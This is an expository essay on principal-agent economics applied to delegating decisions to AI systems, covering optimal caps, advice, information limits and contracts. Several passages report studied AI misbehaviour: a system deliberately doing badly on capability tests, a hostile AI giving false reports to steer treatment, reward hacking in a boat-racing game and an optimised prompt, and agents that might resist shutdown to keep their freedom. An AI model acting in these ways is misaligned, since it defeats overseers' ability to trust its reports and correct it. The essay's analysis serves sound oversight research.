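| Box | Equally likely contents | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
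|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Agent only |

Neither party opens box 3. The principal averages (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 on her own, and the agent averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) / 5 = 1.9 for her. Herrmann and colleagues then make him misaligned by having him charge a fee, which she would rather not pay. She still gains from delegating if the fee is below 1.23.

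This misalignment is mild, since he still opens the right boxes. If somebody also bribed him to open box 3, the average payoff he gets her would fall only to 1.57, well above what she gets alone. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an agent's reach could in principle outweigh even hostility. If the worst option the agent can find is better for the principal than her own best option, she should delegate to him even if he is trying to minimise her payoff.

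They adapt a kind of score that Konek (2023) proposed in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* and that Molinari's proof also uses, rather than calculating these payoffs directly. Each decision is whether to accept a gamble, and refusing always pays 0. The loss score is the expected total of losses on accepted gambles and missed gains on refused ones. When both parties face the same gambles, the total of the gains on offer is the same for both, so the party with the lower loss score also has the higher expected payoff.

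If they face different gambles, the total differs, so Herrmann and colleagues subtract the gains on accepted gambles to get a net score, where lower is better. For the five boxes, the principal's net score is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and the agent's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, which again favours the agent.

The net score differs from the expected payoff with its sign reversed because it counts a missed gain twice, once as a gain not received and again as a loss. The two measures can therefore disagree about whether to delegate. If the agent charged a fee of 1.3, his net score would be −0.27, still better than the principal's −0.11, but she would average 0.6 by delegating and 0.67 by deciding for herself.

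The same problem affects the box that might contain −400. Herrmann and colleagues have the principal pay the agent 50 and conclude from the scores that she should still delegate. But he earns her only 22.92 before the fee, so she would be about 27 worse off than if she left the box alone. The fee looks worthwhile because the score, applied as defined, includes a penalty of 87.5 for the gains she misses by never opening the box. A principal who cares about her expected payoff should compare payoffs directly. The argument about reach still holds, since delegating to the agent with five boxes is better on either measure at a lower fee.

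### How well the assumptions hold

The framework describes the agent with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how far language models depart from this benchmark.

The evidence is more favourable for beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen differently worded questions about each case. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, was enough to predict answers to questions held back from the analysis. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the same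 choice was worded as a bet. A principal who delegates to a weaker model would have to know how each problem will be worded as well as what is at stake.

An agent's values are harder to determine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the relative weights on the possible mistakes that best explained the decisions. These fitted weights accounted for 61 to 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the weights that the models themselves reported accounted for only 24 to 60%. The models tested included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have since overtaken, but the result suggests that asking an agent about its values is an unreliable way to learn them. It also suggests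 that clarity is a strong assumption for such systems.

Inferring values from hypothetical choices has its own limits. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. These utilities predicted 94% of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they produced after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons. A utility function that fits one kind of choice may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent does in another.

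Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that an agent was fit to decide. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews tests of whether models' choices fit some set of beliefs and some utility function, and stresses that a model with terrible beliefs and goals can pass them. Many utility functions may also fit the same finite record of choices. A principal who wants to delegate everything needs to agree with the agent about every pair of acts, and a record that fits several utility functions may not show whether they agree.

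The principal must also estimate which problems each party would meet, and rare ones can dominate the result. Suppose the agent with five boxes might also get into a dispute in which the principal loses 20 whatever he does. His advantage disappears if the probability of the dispute is more than about 6%. If she would lose 2,000, a probability of 1 in 1,600 is enough. She could easily watch him handle hundreds of boxes without seeing such a dispute. Herrmann and colleagues recommend their framework for single high-stakes decisions, where she cannot learn by trial, but these are also the decisions where she has the least evidence about the probabilities it needs.

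Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can make things much worse. Their scoring method can't easily represent this, because refusing a gamble always has a payoff of 0. The dispute offers no such option, and neither does the price cut by the stallholder's rival, which cost her the same whatever her friend ordered. The general comparison of expected payoffs can handle both cases. Herrmann and colleagues chose simple gambles to keep the mathematics manageable, and they list richer decisions among the extensions they would like to see.

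Another extension they list would let the problems depend on the state. In the present model, the agent learns nothing about a gamble's quality from being offered it. In a negotiation he often does learn something, since the other side may be offering the deal because they know something he doesn't. An agent who reaches more counterparties will also reach more of those who are better informed than he is.

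## Limiting the choices or information an agent is given

So far the stallholder has either placed the order herself or left it to her friend. She could also let him decide within limits, by ruling out some orders or controlling what he gets to see. The drawback of limits is that her friend's extra knowledge is useful only if he is free to act on it. But that freedom causes problems when his goals differ from hers, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom*.

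Economists call the choice of limits the delegation problem. The principal announces a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set, and the agent takes the one he likes best. She does not pay him according to the result, an approach covered by a separate theory. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff limits as examples.

### The best cap

Suppose the friend now decides how many umbrellas to stock for the season. The right number, in hundreds, is θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He knows θ, but the stallholder does not. If he orders a, she loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. His commission makes him want b more than the right number, so his own loss is (a − θ − b)². She knows b, which is 0.2, or 20 umbrellas, in the main example.

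If she decides for herself, she orders 0.5 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. If she lets him order any number, he orders θ + b, and she always loses b² = 0.04.

She can do better with a cap c on the size of the order. He orders what he wants when that is below the cap, which happens when θ is below c − b, and otherwise he orders c. Her expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1,

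which works out as b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3. Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b. Substituting this gives a loss of

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.2, the friend may order up to 80 umbrellas and the stallholder loses 0.029. The cap affects him only when the right number is above 60. The right number then averages 80, so the cap equals the order she would place if she knew only that he had reached it. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this as the general condition for the best cap. In this example, the cap never leaves her worse off than full delegation would. When the right number is between 60 and 100, an order of 80 is at most 20 off, while his order without the cap would always be 20 off.

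The best cap falls as the bias rises. At b = 0.5 it is 50 umbrellas, the number she would order without him. He always wants at least that many, so he orders 50 and she gains nothing by delegating.

More elaborate delegation sets do not help here. Suppose she also forbids a range of orders of width w below the cap. When he wants a number inside the gap, he moves to the nearer edge, which is as likely to be above his favourite as below it. In those cases he still orders b too many on average, but his orders are more scattered, so her average loss rises from b² to b² + w²/12. A minimum order would be worse still, since he already orders too many. Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmström with proving, in 1977, that the best delegation set is an interval when the state is uniform, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant.

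Later work relaxed these assumptions. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change with the state and found that an interval remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the principal should permit only two actions. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek characterised the best set of permitted actions more generally and showed that intervals are optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

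The distribution of the state also matters, as an example from Jia shows. Suppose the stall will need either 40 or 90 umbrellas, with equal probability, and the friend wants to order 10 more than that. If the stallholder permits only orders of exactly 40 or exactly 90, he always picks the right one, because 40 is closer to the 50 he wants and 90 is closer to 100. The best cap, 90, still lets him order 50 when she needs 40, and it loses 0.005 on average. With a constant bias, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval to be best is that the state's probability density does not fall too steeply, and a smaller bias allows a steeper fall.

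### Asking for advice

The stallholder might prefer to keep the decision and ask her friend how many umbrellas she needs. Economists call this cheap talk, because he can say anything without penalty and she can do as she likes with the answer. If she believed his answer, he would add 20 to the true number. If she subtracted 20 to correct for this, he would add 40, so no exact figure he gives is credible.

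In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an adviser in this position reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. With b = 0.2 there are two intervals, and the friend in effect says either "fewer than 10" or "at least 10". The stallholder then orders the middle of that interval, 5 or 55. When the right number is exactly 10, the friend wants 30, which is equally far from 5 and 55. Below 10 he prefers 5, and above 10 he prefers 55, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.061.

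The same reasoning makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 80 umbrellas here, so a third does not fit. If b is 0.25 or more, a second does not fit either, and his advice is worthless.

| Stallholder's expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks for advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Delegates fully | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
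| Delegates with the best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.2, the principal does better by letting a biased friend order whatever he wants than by asking him and deciding for herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the general result that a principal would rather hand over control than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

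In the uniform case, if advice comes in N intervals, the stallholder loses 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is more than the b² she loses by delegating whenever N is at least 2. Asking removes the bias on average, because she always orders the middle of the interval, but it leaves most of what he knows unused. Delegating uses everything he knows and leaves a constant error of b. When the bias is small, delegating loses much less. If he wants one umbrella too many, advice comes in seven intervals and loses 0.0033, while delegating loses 0.0001.

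Full delegation remains better than advice until the bias reaches about 29 umbrellas, where b² = 1/12. If the right number could be anywhere from 0 to 200, the limit would double to about 58, because she would have twice as much to learn from him.

To get these gains, she must not overrule him afterwards. When he orders 50 umbrellas under the cap of 80, she can work out that she needs 30 and will be tempted to change the order. If he expects her to change it, his order becomes cheap talk, and he will inflate it. In Dessein's model, even a right of veto usually lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

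### Who has real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that having formal authority, the right to decide, often does not mean having real authority, control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies the distinction to systems that select which options a user sees, and sums it up by saying that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, one division of a firm reports what it has inferred from its observations, and the other takes the advice at face value. The informed division gets the decision it wants regardless of who has formal authority.

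The friend in this example already knows the right number of umbrellas, but in practice he might have to find it out. Aghion and Tirole observed that giving an agent discretion can encourage it to gather information. The friend would have no reason to look for the right number if the stallholder were going to ignore whatever he found.

Ball and Gao turned this idea into a delegation problem. Their agent starts uninformed and chooses how much effort to put into an experiment that may reveal the state. To add this to the umbrella example with b = 0.2, suppose it costs the friend e²/20 to find out the right number with probability e. His best e is then ten times his gain from knowing it. If he finds out nothing, he wants 70 umbrellas, 20 more than the average need.

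| What he may order | His gain from knowing | Chance that he finds out | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.083 | 83% | 0.054 |
| Up to 80 | 0.062 | 62% | 0.065 |
| Up to 60, or exactly 80 | 0.071 | 71% | 0.048 |

The cap that was best for an informed friend is now worse than no cap. It stops him from acting on bad news about a wet season, so he makes less effort to find it, and when he knows nothing he still orders 70.

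The last row adds a gap around that order. A friend who has learned nothing must now choose between 60 and 80, which he likes equally. Ball and Gao assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the friend orders 60. The gap makes staying uninformed less attractive to him and brings his uninformed order closer to the 50 that the stallholder would choose. It rarely matters to a friend who knows the right number. Ball and Gao found that a set with a cap and a gap around the agent's favourite uninformed choice is optimal when the bias is small enough.

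They also found that for some costs of effort the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. If the friend were unbiased and uninformed, he would want to order 50, just as she would. To punish him for staying uninformed, she would have to forbid the order she would want him to place in that case.

### If the principal does not know the bias

The cap of 80 relies on the stallholder knowing that her friend wants 20 too many. If he actually wants 40 too many, she loses 0.088 under that cap, more than she would lose by ordering without him. If he wants 20 too few, the cap never restrains him and she loses 0.04, as she would under full delegation.

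Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study the same uniform case in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, but their agent is an AI system with an unknown upward bias. As long as no possible bias is too large, the best cap is

1 − √E[b²],

so it depends only on the average squared bias. The resulting loss is E[b²] − (2/3)E[b²]^(3/2) − (2/3)E[b³], which reduces to the earlier formula when the bias is known.

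Suppose the stallholder thinks her friend is equally likely to be honest or to want 40 umbrellas too many. The average squared bias is 0.08, so the best cap is about 72 umbrellas. Her average loss is then 0.044, compared with 0.08 under full delegation. If she could find out which kind of friend he was, she would let an honest friend choose freely and cap the other at 60, and her average loss would fall to 0.037.

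Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of caps she might offer her friend to find out how biased he is. The more biased he is, the more he wants a loose cap, but she wants the loose cap to go to an honest friend.

Tests of ability can help when menus do not. An AI system may deliberately do badly on a test, but it cannot pass one that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who tests a system and then decides what to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, she can do as well as if she knew each system's abilities and bias, because the badly biased systems cannot pass the tests required for more freedom. If more capable systems are more biased, they can pass for weaker ones by doing badly on the tests, and the designer can do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

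Finding out a particular friend's bias before setting the cap can't make the stallholder worse off, but she can lose more with friends drawn from a group whose biases vary less around the same average. If she knows that her friend wants 40 too many, she loses 0.075 with the best cap. If she thinks that he is equally likely to want 30 or 50 too many, she loses 0.073, because the cap limits the damage from the more biased friend while the less biased one still makes good use of his freedom. Bergemann and colleagues call a smaller spread of possible biases greater interpretability, and conclude that more of it can raise the loss when the average bias is large.

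### If the principal does not know the odds

The principal may also not know how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the constant known bias but judges each rule by its loss in the worst state. By this standard, a fixed cap is no better than full delegation. With b = 0.2, both full delegation and the cap of 80 have a worst-case loss of 0.04, and no other fixed set has a lower one.

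A random rule has a lower worst-case loss. In the example, the bias b is 0.5 and the best fixed rule can lose 0.25. Suppose the principal requires an order of exactly 25 with probability 1/3, and otherwise allows anything from 50 to 100. Requiring 25 does badly when the need is high, and allowing 50 to 100 does badly when it is low, so the mixture never loses more than 0.1875 on average. The best random rule, with a worst-case loss of 0.166, always permits one low default order and forbids a range just above it. Above that range, it sometimes allows an interval with random endpoints. The same rule is still the best if the principal knows only that the bias is between 0 and 0.5.

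At b = 0.2 the improvement nearly disappears, since the best random rule has a worst-case loss of 0.0393 compared with 0.04. The simple cap reduces the average loss under uniform needs by more than a quarter, and it does no worse than full delegation in any state. A principal who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to choose the cap. He and colleagues reply that the principal need not expect the worst case, and that their rule gives her a guarantee whatever the probabilities.

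Jia considers a principal who knows the average state but not its distribution. If the agent's bias is not too large, the principal's best rule is to draw a cap at random, announce it and let the agent choose freely below it. Any fixed cap performs badly under some distribution with that average, and randomising protects the principal against all such distributions at once. Jia concedes that legal caps are rarely set by an actual lottery.

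### Limiting what a possibly hostile AI sees

A cap on the agent's choices protects the principal when the agent is biased in a known direction. Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer who can't tell whether an AI system shares their goals completely or wants to harm them. The designer makes the decision and controls what information the AI gets.

In the main example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating one of these patients has a payoff of 1, treating anyone else has a payoff of −1, and leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. Without further information, the designer treats nobody, since treating everyone would have an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

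The designer can let the AI see an attribute that divides the patients into two groups, one with 40% of the patients and the other with 60%. Only the AI knows how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats a group if the reported share is at least half. The AI can report falsely, but its report must fit the group sizes and the overall share of patients who need treatment, 40%, because the designer knows both.

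At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI reports this. The designer treats them and gets 0.4. At worst, the attribute is just as informative but the AI is hostile. It reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do, which fits the known rate because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, and gets −0.6.

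A less revealing attribute limits the damage a hostile AI can do. Suppose the attribute singles out slightly under 20% of patients. The larger group would qualify for treatment only if at least half of it needed treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients. The designer would know that a report implying this was false. A hostile AI can therefore only get the small group treated, which loses about 0.2, and an honest AI can gain about 0.2 in the same way.

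| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (distrust point) | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% (hedge point) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| An attribute that singles out 40% (trust point) | 0.4 | −0.6 |

If α is the weight the designer puts on the worst case, the distrust point is worth 0, the hedge point 0.2 − 0.4α and the trust point 0.4 − α. The designer should choose the trust point if α is below 1/3, the hedge point if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the distrust point if α is above 1/2.

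The hedge point exists only when between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment. When fewer than a third do, even the attribute for the trust point leaves a large group that a liar cannot plausibly recommend for treatment. Each extra patient whom the AI can influence then improves the best case as much as it worsens the worst case, so the designer should choose full trust if α is below 1/2 and no trust if α is above 1/2.

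The best attributes pick out rare groups, because the designer cannot control how the AI will use an attribute, only how many patients it can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and an attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly, because the known rate rules out treating the rest. If 50% need treatment, the same attribute gives much less protection, because a hostile AI could report that the patients who need treatment are in the larger group and get 99% of patients treated.

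Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how informative an attribute can be. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the weights are intermediate, the best attribute can identify some patients who certainly need treatment, but can't rule out the need for any patient. Suppose 30% need treatment and α is 1/2. The designer does best with an attribute that can identify about 16% of patients as certain to need treatment and ensures that at least 16% of any group need it. Even the worst group that a hostile AI could recommend would then contain some patients who benefit. This choice is worth about 0.027, whereas without such limits the AI would be worth nothing at that weight. However, it requires the designer to know in advance how informative the attribute can be, which is demanding when the attribute's meaning is still unknown.

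The worst and best cases both make extreme assumptions about the attribute. The worst case gives a hostile AI the most power to do harm, and the best case is equally generous to an honest one. If the 40/60 attribute instead has nothing to do with the need for treatment, a hostile AI can still make the designer treat a group in which 40% benefit, but the designer loses only 0.12 rather than 0.6, and gains nothing from an honest AI. If the attribute is equally likely to be useless or perfectly informative, the designer gains 0.2 on average from an honest AI and loses 0.36 from a hostile one. The designer should then prefer showing the AI the attribute to showing it nothing only if the probability of hostility is below about 36%, compared with 40% when the attribute is certain to be perfect. In this example, dropping the extreme assumptions weakens the case for trusting the AI.

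The objection is stronger against the assumptions about the AI. Fudenberg and Liang model only a completely loyal AI and a completely hostile one, and they leave partial alignment to future work. An AI with a bias like the one the friend's commission creates would often recommend the right patients. They also model a single decision about all patients, whereas a hospital could stop after treating the first fifty patients in the recommended group if it found that none of them benefited.

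## Paying an agent whose effort cannot be seen

A cap limits what an agent may do and requires no payment, but it can't make him try harder. Suppose the stallholder sends her friend to run a second stall at a fair, where a successful day is worth 20 to her. The chance of success is 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't, and hard work costs him 2. She will see the takings but not how hard he worked, and a bad day can happen either way. Arrow called this problem hidden action, and economists also call it moral hazard.

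Since she can't pay for effort, she pays for results. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit the standard model to Bengt Holmström's work of 1979 and that of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. The principal announces a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses an action. Three conditions restrict what she can offer:

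- The participation constraint: the agent must expect at least as much from the contract as from turning it down, which is worth 0 here.
- The incentive constraint: he must expect at least as much from the action she wants as from any other.
- Limited liability: payments cannot be negative, so he never has to pay her.

### One contract

Leave aside any rivals who might see the contract and react to it. The stallholder pays w after a success and nothing after a failure. Her friend works hard if

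0.9w − 2 ≥ 0.5w,

which means that w must be at least 5. The participation constraint, 0.9w − 2 ≥ 0, needs only 2.22, so it holds easily. At exactly 5 he is indifferent, and the model assumes that he then does what she prefers, because a slightly larger payment would settle the matter.

She expects to keep 0.9 × (20 − 5) = 13.5, and he gains 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, for a total of 16. If she could see his effort, the total would still be at most 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, but she would pay him only 2 for working and keep all 16. Hidden effort therefore shifts 2.5 from her to him without reducing the total.

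Without limited liability, she could get the whole 16. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe the usual method as selling the project to the agent. The friend pays her 16 in advance and keeps whatever the stall earns. On average, he then breaks even if he works hard and loses 6 if he doesn't. But he needs to have the 16 and be indifferent to risk, because even if he works hard, he has a one in ten chance of losing everything he paid.

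| Arrangement | Does he work hard? | She expects | He expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | No | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bonus of 5 for success | Yes | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| He buys the day's earnings for 16 | Yes | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The stallholder will not always want to pay for effort. If success is worth V to her, the bonus leaves her with 0.9V − 4.5 and paying nothing leaves her with 0.5V, so she prefers the bonus only if V is above 11.25. But hard work adds 0.4V and costs 2, so it is worth doing whenever V is above 5. If success is worth 10, hard work would raise the total from 5 to 7, but she still prefers to pay nothing because she would keep only 4.5 after the bonus, rather than 5.

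### Paying for evidence of effort

If the agent has many possible actions, the principal can find the cheapest contract that makes him choose each one, and then pick the action that leaves her the most. Each step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions and three possible rewards for the principal:

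| Cost to the agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best contract pays 3 for the reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. Under this contract, the agent chooses the most costly action, and the principal expects 3.5. She prefers the reward of 1 to 0 but pays nothing for it, because it is three times as likely under the middling effort as under the most costly action.

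Such a contract can leave the principal with little if the agent has an action she doesn't know about. Suppose one such action takes no effort and gives the reward of 7 slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise nothing. He would choose it, leaving her with about 0.67. If she instead gave him half of every reward, she would expect only 3 from the known actions. But he can get 1 from those, so he would switch to an unknown action only if it brought in at least 2, and she would keep at least 1. Dütting and colleagues report a general theorem by Gabriel Carroll (2015) that a fixed share gives the best guarantee when the agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about.

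### Work that nobody measures

Paying by result can also do harm if the job has several parts. Suppose the friend will work eight hours for a flat wage and divide them as the stallholder asks. Each hour of selling is worth 5 to her, and each of the first four hours spent looking after the goods is worth 10. She asks for four hours of each and gets 60, less the wage. If she adds a bonus for sales, he works ten hours but spends all of them selling. She gets 50, less the wage and the bonus. A matching bonus for looking after the goods would solve the problem, but she can't measure how well he does it.

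Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this multitask problem in 1991. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, it may be best to weaken or remove the reward for a measurable task to protect the tasks that nobody can measure. Holmström and Milgrom's example was a teacher on a fixed salary. Pay linked to test scores would encourage the teacher to spend time on test preparation instead of creative problem-solving.

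Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, observed a similar effect in software. In a text game, an agent can give up a reward to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe, and then warn the partner. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its game score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but agents checked for danger in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the unsafe option always looked the most valuable. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% under one change and to zero under another.

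### Objectives as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts leave gaps, because nobody can foresee everything, writing it all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of AI objectives. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a reward function fixes how much it gets for each action in each state. A program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to plan for them.

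The multitask result implies that a designer who can reward a self-driving car reliably for speed but only poorly for courtesy to other drivers should make the reward for speed weaker than it could be. Designers could also apply the idea of selling the project to the agent, which for software would mean rewarding the wider results of its work. A program that tags photographs for a social network, for example, might also be rewarded for advertising revenue or penalised for bad publicity.

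Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that better rewards alone will be enough. In an example they borrow, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover them either walks around the vase, because law and custom fill the gap and she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Instructing the robot to disturb as little as possible would not replace this knowledge, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies. They conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms as people do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify a reward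 for each.

### Contracts for agents that learn

The fair lasted one day, but many tasks take several steps, and an agent may accept less pay now to reach a state where the pay is better. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a new contract in each state. The outcome of the agent's action determines both his payment and the next state.

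Their method finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given those responses, and repeats. The last step of the task is solved correctly first, because no later payments affect it, then the step before it, and so on. A task of T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds. The result is an equilibrium from every point in the task onwards, so the principal never relies on a threat that she would not carry out.

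For larger problems both sides have to learn by trial and error. On randomly generated decision trees, the principal's learned contracts brought her within 1–2% of the best possible payoff, although she aimed for the best action in only about 90% of states. Ivanov and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. Players earn 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. Players who learn independently fail to cooperate. With payments of just over 30% of the players' combined rewards, the principal got them to do as well as fully cooperative players. New players who learned from scratch under these contracts followed her recommendations in 80–90% of states. Paying out the same budget as a constant proportion of rewards achieved much less.

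The Coin Game tests how well a principal can target payments, but not how well she handles hidden effort, because she sees every move. During training, she also had access to the agents' own estimates of each action's value to them.

Later work drops other assumptions. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal learns fair reward shares for agents of different types. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the principal and the agents all learn at once. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent who is wrong about how the world works. In 20 small random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, the principal promised such an agent more than it promised a well-informed one, but paid out less and ended up better off.

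In the fair example, suppose the friend thinks that the stall has a 20% chance of getting into the newspaper if he works hard and no chance otherwise, but the real chance with hard work is 5%. The stallholder promises him 10 for a newspaper report. He expects to receive 2, just enough to cover his effort, but on average she pays 0.5 and he loses 1.5. The contract meets the participation constraint because the constraint is based on his beliefs, so it does not protect him from overestimating his chance of success.

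Other recent papers study companies that sell AI services and can secretly use a cheaper model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) pay the provider a share of the value of its answers. The provider chooses a model and how many tokens (pieces of text) to use on each answer. If it would use no tokens on a given model until its share exceeded τ, the best share for the principal to offer for that model is √τ. When τ = 0.04, she should offer 20%, and she gets answers at 80% of the model's top quality. Sometimes the provider will switch to a better model only for a higher share, and the principal has to decide whether the switch is worth the extra pay. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. When simple learning programs played both principal and provider, they settled on contracts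 close to the predicted ones.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that these contracts can fail if the client may leave at any time. If she pays for each success but stops after the first one, the provider gets one payment however long it takes, so it uses the model with the lowest cost per success. In one set of test results, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05, so a success costs about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet. If she pays only when every task succeeds and leaves at the first failure, she never pays, and the provider again chooses the cheaper model. Velasevic and colleagues instead link the final payment to a running statistical test of whether the results look like the better model's. The test is designed to remain valid whenever she stops.

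### Whether payment suits software

Payment can motivate a company that sells AI services, but it is less clear that it can motivate the software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that pay for performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents may not have. Designers could make an agent care about its own finances, but it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, and the contract would be used to manage a problem the designers had created.

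Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, defend treating AI agents as if they maximised money, though they admit this partly conflates the agents with their providers. They expect agents to absorb their providers' goals in training. As evidence, they cite a decline in the coding tool Claude Code's performance on complex tasks after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. But Anthropic made those changes, so the example is evidence about the company's incentives, not the model's.

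Experiments that offer models money directly give the assumption little support. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. The models had room to improve, since they solved only about a quarter of the Sudokus, but the money was never paid and they had no use for it. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

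Models can respond to incentives when the payoffs are part of the task. In another version of Malenfant's game, an agent that checks for its partner loses 0.35 plus a further amount k, but makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total. The agent gains by checking only if its share of that 1 is more than 0.35 + k, which is the incentive constraint again. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to check at shares that differed from this threshold by 0.013 to 0.030 on average. Yet when checking would leave them worse off, Opus 4.8 still did it 46% of the time and Fable 5 did it 98% of the time, so paying Fable 5 to check would mostly reward effort it would have made anyway. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly, and their explanations sometimes put the partner's safety first.

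*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that incentives can work even if AI agents don't want money, because any system that pursues goals will respond to whatever helps or hinders them. This includes legal penalties, but only if they fall on the entity that has the goals, which is hard to arrange for software that runs as thousands of copies. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and it treats continued identity as a possible reward. Kolt's objection is stronger here, since an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

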